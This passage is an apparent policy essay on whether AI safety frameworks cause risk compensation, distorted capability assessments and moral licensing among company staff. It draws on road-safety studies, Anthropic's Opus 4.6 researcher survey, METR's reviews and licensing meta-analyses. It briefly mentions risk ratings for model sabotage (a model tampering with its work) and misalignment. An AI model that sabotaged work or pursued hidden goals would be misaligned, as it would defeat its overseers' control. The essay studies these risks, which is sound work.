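Critics soon challenged the result. When one of them separated cars from motorcycles and removed some of Peltzman's proxy measures, the model showed that regulation had saved lives. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some riskier driving, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says his critics dispute the size of the response but accept the basic theory.

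Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test, because a belt protects only the person wearing it. If belted drivers become careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Vrolix describes several studies that found this pattern. After Britain's law took effect in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties fell by 23% among car drivers, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Evans and Graham used American data from 1975 to 1987 and estimated that the laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, they also estimated that deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

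The most careful later study, Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belts clearly saved car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on anyone else. It used belt-use rates and deaths for all 50 American states and Washington, D.C., from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful, so Cohen and Einav used the introduction of seat-belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that did not come from dangerous roads. With this correction, the apparent harm to pedestrians and cyclists in some earlier studies disappeared.

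They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. A safety measure can therefore do less than its designers expected, even without clear signs that people responded by taking more risk.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, cut deaths among occupants by 5% to 9%. Most estimates again showed no effect on deaths among people outside the car. A few showed an increase, notably those that gave more weight to populous states and looked at states that had tightened an existing law.

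Even the higher estimates suggest that compensation was only partial. Cohen and Einav count roughly 35,000 deaths a year among occupants and 5,000 among others. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save about 2,800 people. If deaths among others rose by 14.3%, the largest increase Evans and Graham found, about 700 more people would die.

Anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, offer stronger evidence of compensation. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes, so the comparison did not depend on which drivers chose the safer car. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated. Some drivers paid less attention because they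 felt safer. Others overestimated how much the brakes protected them in certain conditions, which is the mistake in the last row of Trammell's table.

US crash statistics are consistent with a large effect. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, reports that cars with anti-lock brakes had so many more single-vehicle crashes that the increase almost cancelled the brakes' advantage. Faster driving is one possible explanation. Another is that many drivers didn't know how to use the brakes properly or couldn't press them hard enough.

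The contrast between belts and brakes may arise because drivers feel better brakes at every corner, whereas a belt or an airbag helps only in a crash. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) studied taxi drivers, and Vrolix reports that they compensated more for the brakes than for the airbags. But drivers can respond to belts as well. When Dutch experimenters persuaded habitual non-users to buckle up, the drivers went faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later, according to ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*. Those drivers had just made an unfamiliar change, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who have worn belts for years.

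### From drivers to AI company staff

Unlike drivers, who decide quickly and alone and risk their own lives, AI staff decide slowly and in groups, and most of the people they put at risk are outsiders. Drivers also see enough accidents to correct some of their mistakes, but staff guarding against a rare catastrophe don't get that feedback. The road studies therefore can't show how large any effect would be at AI companies, but they suggest which conditions to look for.

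Hedlund proposed four conditions for risk compensation, which Vrolix summarises. People are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure by taking more risk unless they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and that behaviour isn't tightly controlled. Compensation is possible when all four conditions are met, but that doesn't prove it happens.

Gates are visible, since everyone from Heron's engineers to its chief executive takes part in them. Background work, such as tighter control of who can copy the model's weights, is less likely to make a product manager feel that a bolder launch is safe.

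Visibility may matter less than Hedlund thought. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks, although they thought the helmet was only there to hold the eye tracker, and it couldn't have protected them from anything in the tasks. If the same happened at an AI company, staff might accept more risk of cyberattacks from a model because it had passed an evaluation for biological weapons, but one laboratory study of bicycle helmets is weak evidence for this.

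The second condition is that staff must feel safer because of the framework. AI gates are like brakes in that they are meant to prevent the accident, and people seem to compensate more for that kind of protection. They are also like seat belts in that nobody at Heron's company can feel the chance of a catastrophe fall, so any feeling of safety has to come from hearing that the model "passed." The effect probably depends on how close staff are to the evidence, because a tester who has just watched someone break the filter after forty hours may be more worried than before. A company could measure this by giving two groups of executives identical test results, telling only one group that the model had passed, and asking both how widely they would release it.

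Staff have a motive to accept more risk. An earlier launch brings in revenue and keeps customers from going to a rival, and most of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people outside the company. In Trammell's terms, they value *C* highly. But an engineer who joined to work on safety may want to use a better safeguard to lower risk rather than to launch sooner, so the overall effect depends on whose preferences decide the launch.

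Frameworks can do most to prevent risk compensation by limiting the last condition, control. A driver with new brakes can speed up at once because police rarely watch her. Heron's engineers can't release it without approval, and a rule that stops any model above a threshold leaves them no choice. But only eight of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting development, and OpenAI's leaves the final decision to the chief executive, who may accept any remaining risk.

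Even strict gates cover only some of the choices staff make. A framework may require Heron to pass a biology test but still let its developers release new versions more often, exempt more customers from the filter, or give the model more autonomy. If staff do compensate by taking more risk, they will probably do so through choices like these, and a company that counts only the gates it has passed would miss it.

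## The case that gates distort the risk assessments behind them

A gate can change what staff report without changing how much safety they want. Suppose nobody at Heron's company has become more willing to take risks. The advisers who decide whether the model has reached High know that the company can launch next week if it hasn't, but must spend four months working on safeguards if it has. If those consequences shift their risk estimate, the assessment is distorted, and the company can be left with a risk that its own records don't show.

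Staff can distort a risk assessment without lying. They can look harder for errors when a result is awkward, stop trying new scaffolds once the results look comfortable, or ask colleagues a question that invites a reassuring answer, and each of these choices is easy to defend on its own.

### How the cost of a finding changes the finding

A simple decision rule illustrates the incentive, although no company is known to use it. Let *q* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. If staff declare the threshold crossed and are wrong, the company loses *L*, the cost of needless safeguards. If they declare it not crossed and are wrong, the result is a harm *H*. The expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *L* from declaring and *q* × *H* from not declaring, so staff should declare the threshold crossed when

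*q* > *L*/(*L* + *H*).

With *H* = 9 and *L* = 1, staff declare at any probability above 10%. If the framework attaches heavier consequences to declaring and *L* rises to 9, they wait until the probability passes 50%. At *L* = 81 they wait until it passes 90%, although their evidence and their concern about the harm have not changed.

A higher bar can be reasonable for expensive safeguards, which should require better evidence than cheap ones. But the company bears *L* itself, while most of *H* falls on other people. If staff count only a ninth of the harm, they treat *H* as 1 instead of 9, and the bar is 50% even when *L* is only 1.

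The rule itself changes only what staff decide, so they could openly write that Heron has a 40% chance of being over the threshold and that they will treat it as under. Few people would want to defend that statement to a board or a regulator, so staff who have decided not to declare the threshold crossed also have a reason to write a smaller number. Readers who see only "not crossed" can't tell whether the advisers thought the chance was 4% or 40%.

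### The pressure Karnofsky felt

Karnofsky has described this pressure from inside Anthropic. Under the policy in force until February 2026, he worried most about finding that a model could substantially help state weapons programmes of moderate means, or that it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Either finding would have required safeguards against state-backed attackers, which he considered out of reach without a pause or a severe slowdown.

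He also thought that *L* was enormous and that a pause by one company would prevent little harm to the public, a combination that pushes the bar highest. He felt great pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but writes that he "felt the pressure" and wished the company were not in that position.

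His testimony that the pressure existed deserves more weight than his assurance about the calls, because he took part in the work he was judging. A person whose judgement had shifted slightly under pressure would probably still think their judgement was reasonable. Outsiders can check one of those calls in some detail.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, under the old policy. That policy's AI R&D-4 threshold applied to a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had prepared automated tests to rule this out quickly. If a model scored below a set level, staff could conclude that it was far from able to replace a researcher.

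When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it acknowledged that the model had roughly reached those levels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a score of 0.613 on one set of research tasks, just above the limit of 0.6 that the designer had set. On most tasks in another set, the model scored at or near the maximum. In a further test, it performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the staff's standard one.

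Because the quick route was no longer available, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of how Opus 4.6 handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 technical employees. Anthropic asked the employees whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

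Staff then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Several had also given seemingly inconsistent answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its published result, none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. After an internal team reviewed the evidence, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided that the model had not crossed it.

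That decision can reasonably be defended. The automated tests covered short tasks with clear goals, but an entry-level researcher also has to manage a vague project for weeks and know which parts of it matter to the organisation. Staff named both as gaps in the model's abilities, so a model could exceed the tests' limits without being able to do the job. Still, Anthropic had chosen the tests and their limits in advance, and it replaced them with evidence that left much more room for judgement just when the results stopped being convenient. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, expects companies to make a habit of this and "fall back upon vibes" once their models exceed the limits on tests for dangerous capabilities.

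### METR's review of the reasoning

METR reviewed the part of the Risk Report that relied on this survey in March and April 2026, and saw the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on that evidence alone.

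METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected mainly to the survey's answer options. The lowest probability that an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. Under the illustrative rule with *H* = 9 and *L* = 1, a 40% chance calls for declaring the threshold crossed, because staying silent has an expected loss of 3.6 and declaring has one of 0.6. Yet sixteen people who all put the chance at 40% would have produced the result that Anthropic published. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

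METR thought the survey's wording might also have led employees to understate what the model could do, but considered this a minor problem. The survey had "ASL 4" in its title and opened by stating that Anthropic would use it to rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR was also uneasy that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Checking only one group's answers can bias a result even when every conversation is honest. Suppose four of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but two of them misread the question and ticked "unlikely", while three of the other 12 misread it the opposite way. The first count would be five against 11, as in Anthropic's survey. If staff contacted only the five, they would correct three errors and miss two, and would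 report that two people thought the model met the threshold when four did. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been 15 employees below 50% and one without a direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to restore the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements in the question. Leaving out "modest" had made the published result sound slightly stronger than it was.

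METR also saw problems beyond the survey itself. Its earlier research on software developers had led it to doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. It also argued that a model could speed up AI progress dangerously without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. If so, ruling out full automation would leave much of the risk unexamined.

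Several of these errors and choices made the model look safer, as we would expect if the gate had distorted the assessment. But Anthropic had less at stake in this finding than it seems. AI R&D-4 required a level of security that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6 and a written case showing that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had promised to write a report to that standard for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". It had therefore already incurred most of the rule's *L*. The company might still have feared bad publicity or the next threshold up, but haste and inexperience with surveys could explain the same flaws.

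The promise itself is a useful remedy. If Heron's makers build the safeguards for High before anyone decides whether the model is at High, a High rating will no longer delay them by four months, and the advisers will have less reason to prefer one answer. This works only for safeguards that a company can realistically build early, which excludes the ones that worried Karnofsky.

METR agreed with the rating partly because of its own tests, and partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic couldn't have had those months of evidence when it decided to release the model. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's reasons at the time were weak, and the same method could clear a model that had crossed the threshold.

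### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 drops this language, as GovAI explains, and specifies safeguards only for the next capability level. Protecting model weights against state-level attackers, formerly a requirement for later models, is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

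In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company rates the overall risk from its models, including internal models that may pose significant extra risk, and explains why it is going ahead. A report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk other companies already impose.

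Karnofsky expected staff to write more candidly under these rules because a Risk Report only has to state the level of risk, whatever it is. He thought that under the old policy, the writers would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough, because the alternative was a pause. Version 3.0 lowers *L*, which should make people more willing to admit that a threshold has been crossed.

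But a finding that imposes little burden may also prevent little harm. Suppose that a strict policy has *L* = 9 and its safeguards prevent the whole harm of 9, so staff declare once they see a 50% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. A looser policy has *L* = 1, but its safeguards prevent only half the harm, so the benefit of declaring is 4.5 and staff declare at 1/(1 + 4.5), or about 18%. If the chance is 30%, staff declare only under the looser policy, which cuts the expected harm from 2.7 to 1.35. If the chance is 60%, they declare under both, and the strict policy prevents all the harm while the looser one leaves an expected 2.7. On these invented numbers, the looser policy is better only in doubtful cases.

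GovAI disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would not get the same reaction. GovAI became more favourable after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment to pause and fallen behind its rivals. Or it could have kept the commitment and then used an escape clause that let it relax safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, but this would have rewarded staff for arguing that the extra risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI preferred an open change of policy to either, but noted that the company still evaluates its own work.

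Mowshowitz agreed that breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it quietly later, and gave Anthropic credit for its openness. But he objected in thezvi that people had relied on the old promises. He cites a critic of the company who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Readers who feel misled may not believe the next reassuring rating, even if staff arrived at it honestly.

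Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to point to less careful rivals as a nearly universal excuse for proceeding. If so, the rewrite could shift the distortion to assessments of rivals' models. Staff who want to launch would no longer need to understate what their own model can do, but they would gain by overstating what rivals' models can do, which they know much less about. Approval by the board and the Trust is a check on this argument, though neither knows more than staff do about a competitor's unreleased models.

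### Ratings after the change

If the old policy had suppressed bad news, Anthropic's risk ratings should have risen once the consequences became lighter, even if the evidence had not changed. The longest series of ratings concerns sabotage, the risk that a model inside an organisation tampers with its work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated a closely related risk "very low, but not fully negligible" under the old policy. Anthropic's first report under the new policy, in February 2026, called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

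This near-identical wording suggests that the policy change had no immediate effect on the rating. But the pilot was practice for a possible future duty, and little depended on its result, so the old rules may not have distorted it anyway. The highest of the four ratings in February was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached the next level in chemical and biological weapons could have forced a pause. Staff may therefore have written more freely about this risk than they would have before, but they had not previously rated it on the same scale.

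Later ratings did rise. In April, Anthropic described a newer model's risk from misalignment (harmful behaviour its makers did not intend) as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still described the alignment risk from the company's most capable public model as very low. Three weeks later, the August Risk Report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

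Public incidents are a simpler explanation for that step than the candour Karnofsky hoped for. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An honest assessor would raise the rating after real incidents, and a biased one would probably have to as well, because readers could see the incidents. The models had also become more capable. Because the policy, the models and the public evidence all changed within six months, one rating isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. However, the rating stayed at "very low" for five months under the new policy and rose only after the incidents, which fits the simpler explanation better.

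The ratings for automated research are even harder to compare. According to a news story carried by Webull, the August report rated this risk "low" and expressed less confidence than before, because the most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as staying at "low", but the summary table in February listed it as "very low". The February text called the risk "low for the time being" in one passage and "very low" in another. In February, Anthropic also admitted that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood. With labels this loose, a change of one word could reflect a tenfold increase in risk or a different writer's word choice.

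Anthropic's disclosure of a gap in its safeguards was a stronger sign of candour in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers at the centre of the ASL-3 safeguards did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic had listed those classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. That assessment was too favourable because staff had missed the gap, which can happen without any incentive to understate risk. Publishing the gap afterwards reflected badly on the company, and a company intent on good ratings might have described it more vaguely. Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have disclosed it as fully under the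 old policy, when admitting that a required safeguard had been missing might have meant admitting a breach.

Candid passages also do little good if they don't change the conclusion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his criticisms in August but doesn't alter its conclusions. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the report.

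### How to detect a distorted assessment

Results that cluster just below a threshold would be one sign of distortion. Loan officers produce this kind of pattern when they rework a borrower's score until it passes. If 20 results fell in a narrow band around a threshold and nothing had pushed them toward one side, about half should fall on each side, and 15 or more would fall on the passing side only about 2% of the time.

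Anthropic's few published scores show no such pattern. Opus 4.6 scored just over the threshold on one set of research tasks and just under it on a set of 45 hard programming problems, where it solved 21.24 on average and the threshold was half. Claude Opus 4 is a clearer case. In a trial on planning to acquire biological weapons, people helped by the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and the threshold for ASL-3 was 2.8. Staff could have used that result as an excuse not to apply ASL-3, but the company applied it anyway.

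The problem may not show up in scores alone, though, because staff who can set an awkward score aside have no need to lower it, as the move from automated tests to a survey shows. A better record would list every test result with the decision that followed. Reviewers could then count how often staff overruled results that indicated danger and compare that with how often they overruled results that indicated safety.

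Definitions that change as models approach them are another warning sign. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 might be close to the AI R&D-4 threshold with highly effective scaffolding. Version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold later that month. The new threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year, a measure Anthropic had previously used for the next level up, AI R&D-5. The company also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it declared the standard met, and thezvi lists changes to inconvenient requirements among the old policy's failings.

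Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed, although the timing looks bad. Some changes also have reasons unrelated to how close a model is to meeting a definition. Anthropic stopped focusing on radiological and nuclear weapons in its Risk Report because would-be makers lack materials more than knowledge. There would be more reason for suspicion if a company loosened definitions mainly when a model was close to meeting them and tightened them mainly when none was, but one rewrite is too little evidence to establish that pattern.

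The most direct test for distortion is to have insiders and outsiders score the same evidence. Two METR reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments came close to this. METR found the case on automated research inadequate, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's sabotage rating and found the evidence generally clearly represented. In both reviews, METR ended up near Anthropic's rating but differed over how well the evidence supported it. That difference may only reflect outsiders demanding more proof than insiders do. METR was also not wholly independent in the automated-research review, as it discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although the company removed nothing.

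All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes more than its rivals. Distortion at other companies would therefore be harder to see, and Anthropic's openness about a flawed survey shouldn't count as proof that its assessments are worse than theirs. None of the evidence compares the same staff with and without a gate.

Anthropic could make that comparison the next time it surveys its employees. It could randomly give half of them a survey that says which safeguards their answers might trigger, and the other half the same questions under a neutral title, with no mention of a threshold. Everyone would answer with a percentage, and staff would follow up with a random sample of respondents regardless of their answers. If the first group reported clearly lower probabilities, the consequences attached to the answer would have caused the difference. A survey of sixteen people could detect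 only a very large effect, but Anthropic has many more technical staff than that.

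## Whether doing safety work licenses later risk-taking

Staff who judge a model's dangers accurately might still accept more of them after doing good safety work, because the work makes them feel or look responsible. Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments on this effect, called moral licensing, but apparently none with AI company staff. The results conflict so much that some researchers doubt the effect exists.

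### Credits and credentials

The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller started this research in 2001 with three studies of prejudice. Chambers's *Revisiting moral licensing* (2023) describes one in which some participants could pick a Black woman for an imaginary job. Those who picked her were then more willing to prefer a White man for a second job than people who had never had that chance. Monin and Miller also found that participants made more discriminatory choices in a hiring exercise if they had just had an opportunity to reject openly prejudiced statements.

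Psychologists explain such results in two ways. A good deed may earn a person moral credit, so that they still think a later act is bad but feel that the good deed makes up for it. Or the good deed may serve as a credential, which changes how the later act looks. For example, someone who has just hired a Black woman can prefer a White man for the next job and seem to be considering only who suits the job.

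Suppose an engineer at Heron's company has spent a month closing jailbreaks, and a large customer asks her to switch off the misuse filter without the usual checks. If her earlier work acts as moral credit, she knows she shouldn't agree but feels she has earned some slack. If it acts as a credential, she and her colleagues assume the exemption is fine because a careful person decided on it. Credit should run out once she has used it, but a credential can make exemptions seem acceptable at every launch.

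It is hard to distinguish between these explanations using Monin and Miller's hiring experiment. Ethan Meyers, who reviewed a plan to repeat it, objected that it measured people's preferences without testing whether a good record changed how anyone interpreted those preferences.

Both explanations differ from risk compensation, in which people take more risk because the danger is lower, with no moral element needed. A manager acting on a moral licence might release Heron more widely because of a new filter, even if the filter was for a different model.

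### How large the effect is

Researchers measure licensing by comparing people who did a good deed with people who didn't. They divide the difference between the two groups' average behaviour by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. They call the result *d*, or *g* when they adjust it for small samples. In Monin and Miller's original work, *d* was 0.87, which is large for psychology.

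In a hypothetical launch decision, advisers' tolerance for risk follows a bell curve and 10% of them would approve a doubtful release. If recent safety work raised everyone's tolerance by a *d* of 0.87, about 34% would approve it.

In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average *d* of 0.31, which would raise approval to about 17%. The studies had 7,397 participants, an average of about 81 each. An experiment needs about 330 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, so most of these studies were probably too small. Small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when they happen to overestimate an effect, and if journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high.

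Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tested for this bias. They started from a 2017 dataset with an average effect of 0.32 and checked it against the smaller 2015 dataset. The 2017 dataset listed one effect of about 0.5 as more than 3 because the original paper had mislabelled a statistic. After they fixed errors and merged results from the same participants, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

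Kuper and Bott then corrected for unpublished studies in two ways. The first was a regression that compares each study's effect with its imprecision. If small studies with weak results have gone unpublished, the remaining small studies will show larger effects than the big ones, and the regression extends that trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This gave −0.05, or no licensing. The second was a selection model, which estimates how likely journals were to publish a non-significant result and adjusts for the missing ones, and it gave 0.18. They warn that the regression estimate may be too low and the selection model's estimate may still be too high.

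In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024), Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues criticised the earlier meta-analyses for including only studies by researchers who had predicted licensing. Other researchers had run experiments with the same structure but expected one good deed to lead to another. Ferguson and colleagues included both kinds, for a total of 217 effects from 31,242 participants.

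Licensing appeared reliably when researchers measured whether people went on to do something bad, such as cheating (effect size *g* = 0.25), but not when they measured whether people did less good, such as giving less to charity. If AI company staff follow the same pattern, safety work would be more likely to make them approve a doubtful exemption than skip an optional test.

Ferguson and colleagues also found the opposite of licensing in studies where people agreed to a small charitable request before hearing a larger one. The early good deed made later ones more likely, with an effect of 0.44, larger than the one for licensing. In one study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. A framework that begins with modest tests could work the same way, since engineers who have agreed to two days of testing may find it harder to refuse a month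 of work on safeguards.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Large replications have mostly found less licensing than the original studies. Many laboratories together repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 3,134 people and found a *d* of 0.15, about a sixth of the original effect. Kuper and Bott cite two other sets of replications, with 801 and 1,274 participants, that found no licensing.

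Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the hiring experiment online with 932 Americans. Reviewers approved the plan before data collection began, so the team could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. The effect was between 0.02 and 0.08 when participants chose between ethnic groups, depending on whom the analysis included, and between −0.38 and −0.50 when they chose between men and women. The negative effect means that the supposed licence made people less likely to express a preference that others might call prejudiced.

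Attitudes may have changed too much for this to be a fair test. In a review accompanying *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024), Štěpán Bahník suggests that participants twenty years ago may have felt they were choosing the Black or female applicant despite the applicant's race or sex, while participants today may feel they are choosing that applicant because of it. Choosing for that reason could give them a different kind of moral credential, or none.

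In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues randomly chose which studies to repeat so that their results would not depend on one famous experiment. They began with 224 articles, kept about 110 experiments that could run online, and repeated 22 of them, usually with two and a half times the original number of participants. They left one out of the totals because its materials had changed meaning over time, and counted some of the others as two findings, which gave 25 findings in all.

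Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications (two findings, one of them marginally significant). Another 20% of the replications showed that a good deed led to more good behaviour, and 72% showed no clear effect either way. Even if licensing did not exist, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25 tests, so the two that appeared are hardly evidence for it.

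Donnelly and colleagues also calculated that the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found. They conclude that the true effects are much smaller than researchers believed or, in many cases, absent. But they excluded experiments that required people to meet in person, which may explain part of the failure.

### Whether anyone is watching

Licensing may depend on whether someone is watching. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) sorted experiments by whether someone could see what participants did. Participants counted as unobserved if they were alone in a room or online, and as explicitly observed if they gave their answers directly to the experimenter or knew that someone would see them. Those who shared a room without anyone looking at their answers fell in between.

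The full analysis covered 115 experiments and 21,770 people. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 for people who were explicitly observed and −0.01 for people who were not. It was also about zero for people who only shared a room with others. Rotella and colleagues suggest that building a good reputation takes more effort than keeping one, so someone who has already impressed an audience can behave slightly worse in front of it and still keep that reputation. They expect only modest lapses.

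The table applies the main estimates to the imaginary advisers, of whom 10% would approve the doubtful release without any licensing.

| Evidence | Effect size | Advisers who would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller's original result | 0.87 | 34% |
| The same experiment in many laboratories | 0.15 | 13% |
| Blanken and colleagues, no correction | 0.31 | 17% |
| Kuper and Bott, regression | −0.05 | 9% |
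| Kuper and Bott, selection model | 0.18 | 14% |
| Ferguson and colleagues, bad acts only | 0.25 | 15% |
| Rotella and colleagues, explicit observation | 0.51 | 22% |
| Rotella and colleagues, no observation | −0.01 | 10% |

The figure of 0.51 is the best reason to take licensing seriously at an AI company, but it comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, or about 50 people per effect. An experiment of that size would miss a true effect of 0.51 more often than not. Exaggerated results survive in these conditions, and 11 effects provide little data for a statistical correction. The plausible range runs from 0.00 to 0.79, or from 10% to 31% of the advisers. However, the result held up in five of six checks that used different starting assumptions.

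Observed and unobserved experiments may also differ in ways besides the audience, since nobody assigned studies to the two groups at random. Still, if the effect depends on an audience, that would explain why so many online replications failed. Rotella and colleagues found a similar difference between in-person and online experiments, although this comparison did not correct for publication bias.

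They found no sign that licensing is stronger when the second act is morally ambiguous. This is some evidence against the credentials explanation, which predicts that a good record helps most when the act is ambiguous.

### Good deeds by a team or an employer

An executive who has never run a test may approve Heron's launch without giving the engineers who build its safeguards any say. Licensing would then affect the decision only if people can feel freer to take risks because of safety work that someone else did.

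Some experiments suggest that other people's good behaviour can license a person's own bad behaviour. Kouchaki's *Vicarious Moral Licensing* (2011) reported five studies in which people were more willing to express prejudiced attitudes after learning that members of their group had behaved without prejudice. *Taking Close Others' Environmental Behavior Into Account When Striking the Moral Balance?* (Noordewier, Verlegh and colleagues, 2018) found evidence that people also license themselves through the green behaviour of those close to them. An executive might therefore feel more licensed to take risks by the work of a safety team she sees every day than by the work of one in another country. Rotella and colleagues left such studies out of their meta-analysis, so their correction for publication bias can't be used to judge them.

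An experiment by List and Momeni, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, comes closer to workplace conditions. They hired more than 1,500 people for a real job and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. The share of workers who shirked their main duties was 24% higher, in relative terms, in those groups than among workers who weren't told. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing.

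The effect seems to have depended on how the employer described its donation. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports that the 2017 version of the study found a significant effect only when the employer said it was donating to UNICEF "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". The main results were not significant without that phrase, which gave workers a share in the credit for the donation.

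Burbano and Chiles ran a field experiment and found the opposite. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to make market research calls, including five that would end in a voicemail. The workers didn't know that the researchers owned the phone numbers and could see which calls they had made. On average, workers who learned of the employer's good works falsely claimed to have made 0.65 fewer of the five calls. Signing an honour code reduced false claims by 0.54 calls, and combining the two did little more than either alone.

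In a separate survey of about 200 full-time employees, a responsible employer made people feel worse about lying to it, but did not make them feel that they were doing good themselves. This fits the finding that wording mattered in List and Momeni's experiment. Workers may need to feel some ownership of a good deed before it can license bad behavior. That would also fit the phone experiment, where people who said they volunteered for charities misbehaved more, although volunteers differ from others in many ways.

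Both field experiments measured whether workers cheated their employer. A risky AI launch may instead benefit the employer and harm outsiders, so an employee who feels loyal to a responsible company might work harder to get Heron released. In the experiments, neither the employer's good works nor the honour code stopped workers from falsely claiming bonuses. If that holds more widely, a company's good reputation may do little to restrain staff who stand to gain personally from a launch.

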